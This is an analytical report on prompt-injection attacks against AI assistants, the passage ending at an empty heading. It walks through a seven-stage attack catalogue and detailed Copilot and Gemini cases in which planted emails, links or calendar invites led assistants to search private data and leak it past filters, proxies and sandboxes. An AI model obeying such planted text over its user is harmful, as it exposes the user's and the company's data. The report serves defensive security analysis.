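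Claims about the newest models are hard to compare. According to HEAL Security, Anthropic said that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within days of the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed its safeguards with a group of cooperating agents. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied that a jailbreak claimed soon after the launch was real. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, an AISI researcher says that models look easy to break on social media but hard to break in some company papers. One reason may be that people use "jailbreak" for both a single forbidden answer and a method that works reliably on any request. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

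Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to protect. AISI found that basic techniques cheaply remove their trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can switch off any added filters. The developer can't patch copies that other people have already downloaded. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight protein models, though further training might undo it. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone who wants help with hacking may therefore be able to wait a few months for a comparable open model instead of jailbreaking a closed one.

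A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers is better protected, because its customers can't alter the model or switch off the company's filters. But an attacker can download the same model and practice attacks on it without the company detecting them.

### Customer-facing bots, insiders and connected systems

A customer-facing bot accepts text from anyone, so an attacker doesn't need prior access to the company's systems. Many of the bot's rules are the company's own, such as a ban on promising refunds, and a classifier built to catch requests about biological weapons won't enforce them. Enforcement depends largely on the model following its system instructions. Astra's 99.99% rate is reassuring here, but a public bot can face thousands of attempts, and a company with a cheaper or older model can't assume the same rate. If visitors don't have to log in, the company will also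 struggle to link the parts of an attack split across sessions.

An employee who attacks the company's assistant starts with much more access, since employees can often open more files than their work requires. A jailbreak could remove the assistant's restrictions on compiling personal data from those files or on writing malicious code. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training that makes Astra more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, but a trusted employee with a plausible reason for each request may never be flagged.

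Laboratory studies of chat models have limited value for predicting what happens in a connected system. Most measure whether the final reply is harmful, but an agent can do damage through a tool and then give a harmless-looking answer. In one of Mia and colleagues' tests, 91% of plans were unsafe but fewer than 12% of final answers were harmful. The studies also use requests that developers train models to refuse, whereas a thief may only need an agent to do something ordinary, such as forward a contract.

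Gradual persuasion and automated search both rely on feedback from the target, but a stranger who emails Dana normally can't see what her assistant writes. So the most effective direct methods may work less well by email, unless the attacker can buy the same assistant and practise on it first.

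## A catalogue of 36 disclosed attacks, 2023 to early 2026

Disclosed attacks on working products show better than tests on chat models what can happen in a connected system. Brodt and colleagues collected 36 of them from 2023 to January 2026, including both research studies and real incidents, and recorded how many of seven stages each went through. They conclude that attacks have grown from two or three stages to four or more. If so, this supports the claim that attacks are becoming multi-channel, since an attack that stores itself, spreads and sends data out usually needs more than one route.

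### The seven stages

A kill chain is a list of the stages an attack passes through, from entry to final effect. Lockheed Martin popularised the idea in computer security in 2011. It is useful to defenders because they may be able to stop an attack at a later stage even if they can't keep it out. The version for language models has these stages, with the conventional hacking terms in brackets:

1. Entry (initial access). Hostile text reaches the context window.
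2. Overcoming refusal (privilege escalation). The attack jailbreaks the model if it would otherwise refuse.
3. Reconnaissance. The attack gets the model to reveal which data, tools and services it can reach. Conventional hackers usually do this before they break in, but here it happens afterwards and the victim's own model does the work.
4. Persistence. The hostile text stays somewhere the model will read it again. Text in an email or calendar entry takes effect only when the assistant retrieves that item, while text in the assistant's long-term memory can enter every new conversation.
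5. Remote control (command and control). The model keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls, so the attacker can change the goal after entry.
6. Spread (lateral movement). The attack reaches other programs, devices or people. For example, an assistant may copy the hostile text into outgoing mail, or use its permissions to open another application.
7. Final effect (actions on objective). The attacker achieves the goal, such as stealing data, moving money or running code on the victim's computer.

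Attacks can skip stages, so a "four-stage attack" includes any four of the seven. The email that makes Dana's assistant send out a contract could qualify because it enters the assistant's context window, may have to overcome a refusal, stays in Dana's mailbox until the assistant retrieves it, and results in theft.

The authors call these attacks "promptware" because they see them as a new kind of malware, in which the application's language model runs a prompt that acts as the malicious program. They also use conventional malware names for the results, such as "infostealer" for an attack that steals data and "spyware" for one that secretly films the user.

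### Counts by period

The table gives the authors' counts, with percentages and averages calculated from them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| Four or more stages | 0 | 7 (58%) | 15 (71%) |
| Five stages, the most in any case | 0 | 3 (25%) | 6 (29%) |
| Persistence | 0 | 6 (50%) | 12 (57%) |
| Spread | 0 | 3 (25%) | 8 (38%) |
| Remote control through prompts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
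| Average number of stages | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Most of the growth came between 2023 and 2024. After that, the average barely changed, and the share of attacks with five stages rose by only four percentage points. The paper describes persistence and spread as having become standard components, but 13 of the last 21 attacks did not spread.

The jump in 2024 also depends on a comparison with only three earlier cases. If an attack's length were unrelated to its date, randomly splitting the 15 cases from 2023 and 2024 into groups of three and twelve would leave all three cases in the smaller group with fewer than four stages about 12% of the time. Chance alone would produce a rise at least as large as the later one, from 58% to 71%, about 35% of the time. Both calculations are generous because they treat the cases as a random sample of attacks.

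The paper gives the number of attacks with four or more stages as "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and 15 in the analysis. The 15 covers only the last period. Adding the seven from 2024 gives 22, so the abstract is correct as worded but one short. Its figure may be a miscount, or it may have been confused with the number of cases in the last period, which is 21.

Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) repeat the abstract's figure in *ChainWatch* as 21 of 36, without the "at least", to argue for a detector that looks for suspicious sequences of tool calls. Their kill chain has six stages and puts reconnaissance before injection instead of after it, so the order of the stages is open to dispute. The detector is so far only a design, which they have traced by hand through five attack scenarios.

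The targets changed too. Of the last 21 cases, seven involved coding assistants, six involved enterprise tools, three involved agents that operate a computer or a phone, two involved browsers and two involved general agents. The remaining case was a worm, an attack that copies itself from victim to victim. Ten of the 21 attacks were aimed at software developers' tools if we include the worm, which spreads through coding assistants, and the two general-agent cases, which both concern Devin, a product sold as an AI software engineer.

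Coding assistants are attractive targets because they read text from outsiders, such as bug reports, and can often run commands. The change is consistent with the prediction that damage depends mainly on what an assistant can reach. But researchers may also choose these tools because taking over a computer makes a more impressive demonstration than altering a summary.

### Judgement in the coding

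The number of stages depends heavily on what counts as a stage, and the second one, overcoming refusal, is particularly hard to define. In *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, McHugh (2026) points out that "privilege escalation" can mean either getting past the model's refusal training or getting an agent to misuse access it already has. In the second case, there is no refusal to overcome. McHugh puts EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly in the second group.

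This matters because most attacks with at least four stages have exactly four, so losing one would drop them below that mark. If the stage of getting around a refusal were removed from every case, the number with at least four could fall to as few as three of 12 (25%) in 2024 and six of 21 (29%) in the last period, and the rise between the two periods would almost disappear. Removing it from every case would go too far, since some attacks clearly do get around a refusal. For example, one attack on the coding assistant Cursor disguised a request for login credentials as a request for something harmless.

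Persistence has a similar problem. An email stays in a mailbox whether or not it carries an attack, so an attack that arrives by email can count as persistent without any effort by the attacker. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test in its classification of prompt injections. The attacker must intend to modify the agent itself, for instance by writing a rule into its memory. An email waiting in Dana's inbox would fail this test.

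The distinction matters for defence as well as for counting. A system that restricts what outside text can do may still recognise that the email came from a stranger when the assistant retrieves it a month later. But the assistant may treat a rule saved in its memory as trusted guidance, with no record of its source. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that defences also need to control what gets written to memory and how the agent reuses it.

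GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, shows how much these choices can affect a single case. The catalogue gives it four stages. For overcoming refusal, it lists "zero-click RAG", meaning that the attack arrives through retrieval and needs no click. That explains how the text got in, but not what refusal it overcame. Persistence here means that the hostile text sits in a document, calendar entry or email until the assistant retrieves it. The refusal stage might not count under McHugh's distinction, and persistence would not count under Chang and colleagues' test. That could leave only two stages, entry and theft, though the attack would be just as harmful to the company that lost the data.

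The paper's revision reclassified some cases. The first version had five stages, and the revision added reconnaissance and remote control. The revision no longer lists persistence for an attack on Anthropic's computer-operating agent, which leaves that attack with four stages instead of five. For ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, it changed both the type of persistence and the type of spread. A difference of one stage is enough to move many cases across the four-stage line.

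The first version also said that several studies had demonstrated the complete kill chain. The chain now has two more stages, and no attack completes all of them. In a February 2026 essay, Brodt and colleagues still wrote that the kill chain had been demonstrated, though they acknowledged that neither of their two main examples included reconnaissance or remote control.

Some of the rules make attacks look shorter than they were. In one attack on Devin, the planted text got the agent to run code, and conventional malware then gave the attacker remote control and lasting access. The catalogue counts only three stages because neither of these last two steps happened through prompts. That distinction matters little to a company whose computer has been taken over, so the stage count is a poor measure of severity.

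The label "enterprise" covers productivity software, whether or not the victims are businesses. Reprompt, one of the six enterprise cases, did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to The Hacker News. Without it, five of the last 21 cases would be in this category, and the catalogue would have no case of remote control through prompts after 2024.

### Where the cases come from

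The authors describe their cases as "prominent". Such cases are reasonable as examples but weak for measuring a trend, because a short attack on an obscure product is less likely to become prominent than a long attack on a famous one. By contrast, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives its two search queries, its database, its closing date of October 20, 2025, and the 37 attack papers it found. Its selection also has limits, since the search was manual and covered only papers, but another researcher could repeat it and see whether the result changed.

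Most of the catalogue's cases are demonstrations by researchers, and a few people strongly influence the totals. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, produced six of the last 21, and security firms such as Varonis, Zenity and Radware produced several others. At least eight of the 21 date from August 2025, when two of the largest annual hacking conferences were held. Security firms have a commercial reason to look for striking attacks, and a demonstration that ends in stolen data or a self-copying worm attracts more attention than one that stops at a misleading answer. The trend may therefore partly reflect researchers becoming more ambitious.

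There were also more products to attack. Cases rose from one a month in 2024 to about 1.6 a month in the last period, but nobody can tell whether each assistant became more likely to be attacked without knowing how many assistants were in use and how many researchers were testing them.

The paper's examples of real harm are less sophisticated than its demonstrations. In late 2023, a user persuaded a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar, but no sale followed. In 2025, an attacker gained unauthorised access to the dashboard of a cryptocurrency trading agent called AiXBT and took about $105,000 by queuing commands there. The attack did not require the agent to encounter hostile text while working. Attackers who have an easy way in, as in these cases, have little reason to build a long chain.

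### What the catalogue can support

The catalogue gives good evidence that multi-stage attacks work on real systems, but very little evidence of how often they happen. If a researcher has made a working product store hostile text, carry it into another system and send out private data, the attack is possible, even if no criminal has tried it and regardless of how the catalogue's entries were selected. The catalogue contains such results for products from several large companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

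The catalogue also shows how varied the entry points have become. In at least 16 of the last 21 cases, the hostile text arrived in, for example, a web page, calendar invitation, support ticket, source-code file or link, and the victim did not knowingly type it. This doesn't establish that indirect attacks are replacing direct ones, because a catalogue of attacks on connected applications will contain few attempts to persuade a chatbot to break its rules, however common those remain elsewhere.

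The evidence for multi-channel attacks is more mixed, because an attack with many stages may use only one channel. Chang and colleagues distinguish attacks that need several pieces of planted text from those that need only one, and note that a single web page can specify a long series of actions. A five-stage attack may be one email whose instructions the assistant follows to the end. Some attacks do use several channels. In the attack on Cursor, each system passed on the text as part of its normal work. A customer's support ticket was copied automatically into the developers' task tracker, the coding assistant read it there, and the stolen credentials left through a web request.

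The comparison with malware is weakest where it implies that attacks run and multiply by themselves. Only two of the 36 cases achieved remote control through prompts. Of the eight recent attacks that spread, only two copied themselves, while three others used the agent's permissions to reach further programs or services. In *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, Kodem welcomes the paper's focus on whole systems but argues that it relies too much on the malware analogy and includes too little about designing safer systems. Kodem sells security software, so it has an interest in where companies look for solutions, but these counts support its first criticism. The second is less convincing for the revised paper, which reviews about 20 kinds of countermeasure.

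That review found that many of the defences in the research aim to keep hostile text out or stop the model from obeying it, but only three address spread, three address remote control and none address reconnaissance. It also found that every defence offering firm prevention made the product significantly less useful. If entry is as hard to prevent as the reviewers believe, companies will need more ways to limit an attack that has already begun. A list of stages is a practical way to look for gaps in their defences, even where the historical trend is uncertain.

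Criminal use of these methods became clearer soon after the catalogue closed. In March 2026, Google's security firm Mandiant responded to software supply chain compromises that it linked to a group called TeamPCP. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the group stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection against coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. Prompt injection was one of several techniques the group used, and it is unclear how much of the damage it caused.

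## Repeated attacks on Microsoft Copilot, 2024 to 2026

The catalogue covers many products but has little information about what happened after a vendor fixed a flaw. Microsoft's Copilot assistants provide better evidence of this because researchers kept returning to them. Six disclosures between August 2024 and December 2026 make it possible to compare each attack with the defences already in place, and to test the prediction that blocking one way of extracting private data won't stop attackers from finding another.

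Two products share the Copilot name. Microsoft 365 Copilot is the enterprise assistant in Dana's example. The consumer version, Copilot Personal, stores a user's chats and memories, and can read accounts such as Gmail if the user connects them. Four of the six attacks worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reprompt and CoSnitch worked on the consumer version, so they don't show vulnerabilities in the enterprise product.

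Just three teams found the six attacks between them. Johann Rehberger, the independent researcher behind several of the catalogue's cases, published the first. Another team found EchoLeak and ReLeak, initially while at Aim Security and later at Cato Networks, which bought Aim in September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The security firm Varonis found the rest, which its *CoSnitch* (2026) lists together.

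| Case and product | How outside text got in | Data in reach | How data could leave | What the victim had to do | Reported and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden characters, August 2024 (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email or shared document | The user's emails and documents | A link containing invisible text | Use Copilot on the hostile item, then click the link | Full attack reported February 2024; no longer worked by July 2024 |
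| EchoLeak, June 2025 (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Anything in the context window, including chats and retrieved files | An image request passed on by Teams | Ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email | Reported January 2025; fixed by 11 June 2025 |
| Reprompt, January 2026 (consumer Copilot) | A prompt inside a link, then instructions from the attacker's server | Personal details, past chats and memory | Copilot's own web fetching | Click the link | Reported August 2025; fixed January 2026 |
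| SearchLeak, June 2026 (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | A prompt inside a link | Mail, calendar and company files | An image request passed on by Bing | Click the link | Report date not published; fixed early June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 (consumer Copilot) | A prompt inside a link; separately, a web page | Past chats, memory and connected mail, files and calendars | Copilot's own web fetching | Click the link; for the web page, ask for a summary | Reported December 2025; fixed 18 August 2026 |
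| ReLeak, December 2026 (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Mail, documents and other data the user could open | An image request passed on by Bing, a generated document, or the code sandbox | Make a normal request that led Copilot to process the email | Reported 29 July to 20 August 2026; fixed 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

### From links to image requests

Rehberger describes his attack in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. It began with an email or shared document containing instructions for Copilot to search the user's other messages for information such as sales figures or login codes. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote what it found into a link, using invisible characters that correspond to ordinary letters. The link looked normal to the user, but clicking it sent the hidden text to the attacker's server.

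Rehberger needed the user to click a link because Microsoft had already fixed a flaw he reported that leaked data without a click. In 2023, Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot, loaded images automatically. A browser loads an image by sending a request to its web address. If that address contains private data, whoever runs the server can read the data in its logs.

In January 2024, Rehberger sent Microsoft his first report on hidden characters, and Microsoft closed it as low severity within a day. In February he reported a complete attack that stole sales data, and by early July it had stopped working. Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links, but Microsoft didn't answer when he asked how it had fixed the problem. He had also advised Microsoft not to let Copilot run searches automatically, because hostile text could trigger them. Prompt injection still worked after the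 fix.

EchoLeak brought the image request back, this time in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how it got past several defences in turn:

1. **The injection filter.** Microsoft screens incoming text for hostile instructions. The email read like advice to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI, so the filter let it through.
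2. **Retrieval.** An employee later asked Copilot a routine question, and Copilot fetched the email as relevant material. The researchers had made the email cover many workplace topics to improve the odds.
3. **The model.** Copilot followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from everything in its context window.
4. **The link filter.** Copilot put that information into the address of an image. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
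5. **The browser.** Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which lists the sites a browser may load material from. The policy blocked the attacker's server but allowed many Microsoft services.
6. **The trusted service.** One of those services, part of Teams, would fetch an outside address on the browser's behalf. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams delivered the data to the attacker.

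The team had first used SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, for the last step, but the victim then had to accept an invitation. With Teams, the victim didn't have to do anything beyond using Copilot as usual, which made EchoLeak a zero-click attack. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes the same Teams route.

Ravia's account shows that Microsoft's list of permitted image sources was in place before EchoLeak, which got round it through a trusted service. Later attackers reused this method with a different service. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, instead dates the restriction to after EchoLeak.

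Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. This resembles the confused deputy problem. Under David C's rule on dropping privileges, the email could still have misled Copilot, but Copilot could not have drawn on company files. Ravia also reports that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack, so customers depended on Microsoft. Willison (2025), in a post of the same title, noted in June, when the fix was in place, that Microsoft had received the report in January.

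### Links that carry the prompt

Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch all used links containing a prompt written by the attacker. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. The links led to genuine Microsoft addresses, so filters that check link destinations were unlikely to block them.

These attacks combine features of direct and indirect injection. An outsider writes the instructions, but they reach the model as the user's request and so carry the user's authority. A model that ignored every command in emails and web pages would still have followed them. Better separation of instructions from data would therefore not have stopped these attacks, but requiring the user to read and confirm the prompt might have.

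Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes the first of the three attacks, which extracted data through the consumer Copilot's ability to open web pages. The prompt got Copilot to put private data into the address of a page on the attacker's server and then open that page. Copilot had safeguards against this. It usually opened an address only when given a reason, so the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle. It also removed sensitive details from the address, but only on the first attempt, so the researchers had the prompt make Copilot do everything twice, and the second attempt sent the data.

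The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had already revealed. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab. Reprompt is one of the two cases in which Brodt and colleagues found remote control through prompts. The remote-control stage matters because anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the attacker's first request.

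Varonis then tried the same kind of link on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search tool and was surprised that it worked there too. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the prompt told Copilot to search the victim's mailbox and put an email's subject line into the address of an image. The subject line alone may be enough for a thief, since some services put login codes there. The same access covered calendars and company files.

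Microsoft had two defences against the image. The first converted Copilot's answer into plain text so that the browser wouldn't load anything from it, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The second was the list of permitted sites, which still blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing. Bing's image search would fetch an outside address from its own servers, so it could pass the request to the attacker's server, as Teams had in EchoLeak.

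Reprompt and SearchLeak start in the same way, but Reprompt reached a person's chats and personal details in the consumer product, while SearchLeak reached whatever the employee could open at work in the enterprise product. This difference would be expected if damage depends mainly on what the assistant can access.

Severity scores capture this poorly. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes Microsoft's lower score to the need for a click. EchoLeak, which needed no click, scored 9.3. But requiring a click is a small obstacle when an attacker can send a genuine Microsoft link to several hundred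 employees and needs only one of them to click it.

CoSnitch combined a link that pre-filled a prompt with an undocumented setting that made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. It could search any mail, files or calendars that the victim had connected to the consumer Copilot, then send the results out through Copilot's web fetching. In one test, the researchers retrieved an email containing a password. The user had allowed Copilot to read the mail, so neither Gmail nor its permission system had failed.

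In a second part of CoSnitch, hidden text on a web page could write an instruction into Copilot's memory if the user asked Copilot to summarise the page. Microsoft has also found companies using this technique for their own benefit. In one demonstration, the planted memory made Copilot describe a known security flaw as harmless. Changing a password didn't remove the instruction, since it was stored with the user's preferences. Varonis describes the instruction as "persisting forever", but explains in the same report that users can delete it in the memory settings if they know to look.

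The consumer version of Copilot had the Reprompt and CoSnitch flaws at the same time. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, while Microsoft was still working on a fix for Reprompt, so CoSnitch is not evidence that anyone bypassed that fix, though the publication dates can give that impression.

### ReLeak and two new exits

Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, returned to email and to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The victim didn't have to open the message or click anything. If an employee like Dana made a normal request that led Copilot to process the email, Copilot could follow the instructions inside it, find confidential material and send it out. Infosecurity Magazine describes three exits:

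- **Images.** Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server.
- **Generated documents.** Copilot created a file containing an address with the data in it. Microsoft's background software opened that address while processing the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
- **The code sandbox.** Copilot can run short programs in an isolated environment, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The researchers found ways past its network restrictions, so a program could send the data straight to an outside server.

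For the first exit, Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* identify Bing as the service that passed on the request, while Fadilpašić names Teams. If it was Bing, Microsoft had left a way to misuse the same service that Varonis used in SearchLeak, which Microsoft had fixed less than two months before the first ReLeak report.

The other two exits, a document processor and a code sandbox, matter more because they run on Microsoft's servers, and the list of permitted sites restricts only what the victim's browser loads. According to Punto Informatico, the document could leak data after the chat had ended, once Copilot had saved it to the company's file storage. A company monitoring its own network would have had little chance of seeing either request.

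Microsoft had documented the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic, so even a careful customer who read the documentation would not have counted it as a way for data to leave. Like Cato, Rubrik Zero Labs got through it. In an attack called ChatMate, Rubrik used a malicious document to make Copilot run code, escape the sandbox and open a channel to the attacker, who could then send Copilot prompts, read its answers and decide what to ask next. ChatMate is one of very few attacks in the catalogue that give the attacker remote control.

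Fadilpašić reports that in ReLeak, Copilot refused when the email gave it a direct order but complied when the email presented the instruction as a business requirement. This fits Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models mostly recognise familiar attacks. The weakness is awkward for an office assistant because genuine business requirements routinely arrive by email.

EchoLeak had used much the same disguise about eighteen months earlier, in an email that addressed a human reader. Copilot refused direct orders, which suggests that Microsoft's defences against crude attacks had improved, but a politely worded attack still succeeded.

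### What the fixes changed

The attacks first got data out through automatic images, then through links with hidden text, images passed on by Teams, images passed on by Bing, and finally documents and code. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* describes another route. The researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in a spreadsheet that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak recent emails through its diagram feature, though his attack needed a click.

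Microsoft fixed the parts it could repair, such as a filter or a service that fetches outside addresses. An analysis of SearchLeak reposted on SoylentNews describes the resulting guardrails as ad hoc attempts to limit the consequences of an unsolved problem. The fixes targeted the routes by which data could leave, which Willison considers the easiest of his three conditions to remove.

Copilot's record suggests that exits are hard to remove, partly because many are also features employees want. Showing images, creating documents, opening web pages and analysing data can each involve a request to an outside address. Varonis advises companies to treat every permitted site that fetches addresses on request as a possible exit. Following that advice would have identified Teams and Bing, but not the sandbox.

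The fixes may still have made attacks harder. Rehberger's 2024 attack needed only a hostile document and a click, whereas EchoLeak had to get past an injection filter, a link filter and a list of permitted sites. SearchLeak depended on three separate flaws, and Varonis reports that it would have failed if any one of them had been missing. A defence that an expert team can beat may still stop an attacker with less time or skill. However, the three ReLeak exits worked independently, so closing one would have left an attacker with two.

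A possible reason for optimism is that data can leave Copilot through only a finite number of components. Microsoft could list every component that contacts an outside address and prevent any of them from using text that Copilot wrote after reading a stranger's email. Designs such as FIDES work on this principle. Copilot's history is evidence against securing these components one at a time, but it is much weaker evidence about how a stricter design would perform.

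Because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft can also deliver a fix to every customer at once, an advantage that makers of older software lacked. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* confirms that administrators didn't have to do anything about SearchLeak. But customers couldn't protect themselves by installing a patch early, and the waits were sometimes long. EchoLeak and Reprompt each took about five months from report to fix, and CoSnitch took about eight. Microsoft fixed ReLeak faster, with the sandbox taking no more than about seven weeks and the other two exits roughly 12 to 16 weeks.

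The six cases support only part of the claim that attacks are moving from direct to indirect to multi-channel. Rehberger's attack was already multi-channel in 2024, since it came in by email and sent data out through a link. The pre-filled links of 2026 delivered the attacker's words as a user's prompt, which was, if anything, a move back towards direct injection. Attacks on the enterprise product did not steadily require less from the victim either. They first required a click, then none, then one again, then none. The clearest change was that the number of ways to send data out grew as Copilot gained more ways to act.

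### AI agents as flaw-finders

The ReLeak team used AI agents to generate malicious prompts and test them against Copilot. They could practise on the product itself, which gave them feedback that a stranger emailing Dana would lack. ReLeak is therefore an example of automated search moving from the laboratory to an enterprise assistant.

If agents can try variations unattended, attacks take less work to develop, and a fix that blocks one wording stops attackers for less time. The team reported all three flaws within 23 days, which suggests a fast process, though the reporting dates don't show how long the work took. Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't separate what the agents found from what people worked out. Agents are well suited to writing persuasive emails, but noticing that a document processor opens web addresses may have taken a human who knew Microsoft's systems.

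In CoSnitch, Copilot itself helped the researchers. They asked it why a link couldn't run a prompt automatically. Copilot explained its refusals in technical terms, and the researchers used each explanation to form their next question. Eventually Copilot mentioned the undocumented setting while explaining that Microsoft had disabled it. Models sometimes invent such details, so the researchers had to test the setting, and it worked. The method resembles the gradual persuasion that works on chat models, but the researchers wanted information about the product rather than forbidden content. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* notes that Microsoft hasn't explained its fix.

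Defenders can automate the search too. MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric* reports that Microsoft now sells Perception, a product whose agents simulate attacks and help repair the flaws they find. Microsoft can also search its own products before release and with knowledge of the source code, which outsiders can't. Even so, outsiders found ReLeak, in a product that had already suffered a very similar attack.

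### Microsoft's account and the missing victims

Microsoft has said publicly that it fixes these flaws and adds layers of defence. It told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed EchoLeak. After Reprompt, it credited the researchers and promised to keep strengthening its "defense-in-depth" measures, according to CyberMaterial. Defence in depth assumes that any single layer may fail, so it is compatible with the view that prompt injection cannot be completely fixed.

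Microsoft maintains that Copilot reads only what the user already has permission to view. That is true of all four attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and it limits the damage in a company that controls permissions carefully. But an outsider can still use those permissions, which can also be broader than the company realises. In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole. He recommends assuming that agents will find the data and focusing on detecting misuse quickly, which is the kind of service his company sells.

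Most of this evidence comes from sources with a commercial interest. Ravia's report on EchoLeak promotes Aim's own protective software, and Varonis ends its reports by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Varonis's CoSnitch report opens by describing data theft from "enterprises". In *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*, however, Expert Insights found nothing in the report to suggest that Microsoft 365 Copilot was affected. Enterprises might be exposed indirectly if an employee connected a work account to the consumer product.

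Such interests affect which products firms study and how they describe the danger. They are less of a reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because Microsoft fixed them. The repeated attacks also reflect the persistence of two commercial teams, which produced five of the six cases. A rival assistant with fewer published flaws may be safer, or may have attracted less attention. Copilot does attract attention. Microsoft reported in December 2026 that its daily users had increased fivefold in a year.

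None of the six cases has a known victim. Cato was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak, and Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, since Varonis argues that theft through Copilot's web fetching looks like ordinary use. Microsoft is in a better position to know, because many of the requests passed through its servers. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers.

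## Case reports from other platforms, by the channel the attack used

Researchers have found flaws similar to Copilot's in products from Google, Salesforce, Slack, GitHub, Atlassian and OpenAI, which suggests the problem is not particular to Microsoft. In these cases, the hostile text arrived in calendar invitations, sales forms, bug reports and phone notifications. If the underlying problem is that models act on text from outsiders, the same kind of attack should work wherever a model reads such text.

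Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations. Like the catalogue's entries, they show that a route existed but not how often attackers used it. A demonstration may fail on today's version, since most vendors fix the flaw before the researchers publish. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so these reports can't show what share of assistants are vulnerable.

### Shared documents and calendars

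Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, can search an organisation's email, calendars and documents. In GeminiJack, one of the catalogue's cases, the attacker planted hostile text in one of those places. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that an employee's routine search retrieved the attacker's document along with genuine ones. Gemini carried out the employee's request and also the attacker's, which was to run a second search, for example of the sales department's email. It put the results into the address of an image, and the employee's browser sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

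The security firm Noma found the flaw in June 2025 and reported it the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google had resolved it by November, but it is hard to tell how thoroughly. Noma wrote in its blog post that the fix addressed the confusion between instructions and content, but its research lead told SC Media that Google had not disclosed what it changed.

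Old demonstrations may also fail today because platforms have since added checks on what agents do. UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that Google's agent platform now checks an agent's proposed tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules before running them. A check like this should catch GeminiJack's second search, which the employee never asked for. It would probably have more trouble with an attack that stays close to the user's request.

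In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed a flaw in how Gemini handled calendar invitations. Gemini answered questions about the user's schedule and managed events. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked about meetings on a certain day, Gemini read the invitation, wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. Google's separate model for detecting hostile prompts missed the attack because the instructions looked harmless, according to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026). Google has since fixed the flaw.

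Blocking images and outside links, as Microsoft did after several Copilot attacks, would have made no difference here, because the data left through an ordinary permission to create calendar events. The security firm Praetorian, which The Hacker News quotes on a different flaw, concludes that any field, log or file an assistant can write to may become a way to send data out. Willison's third condition, a way to send data out, therefore includes writing anything that an outsider can read. A company could have reduced this risk by changing who can see new calendar events, without altering the assistant.

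### Customer forms and workplace chat

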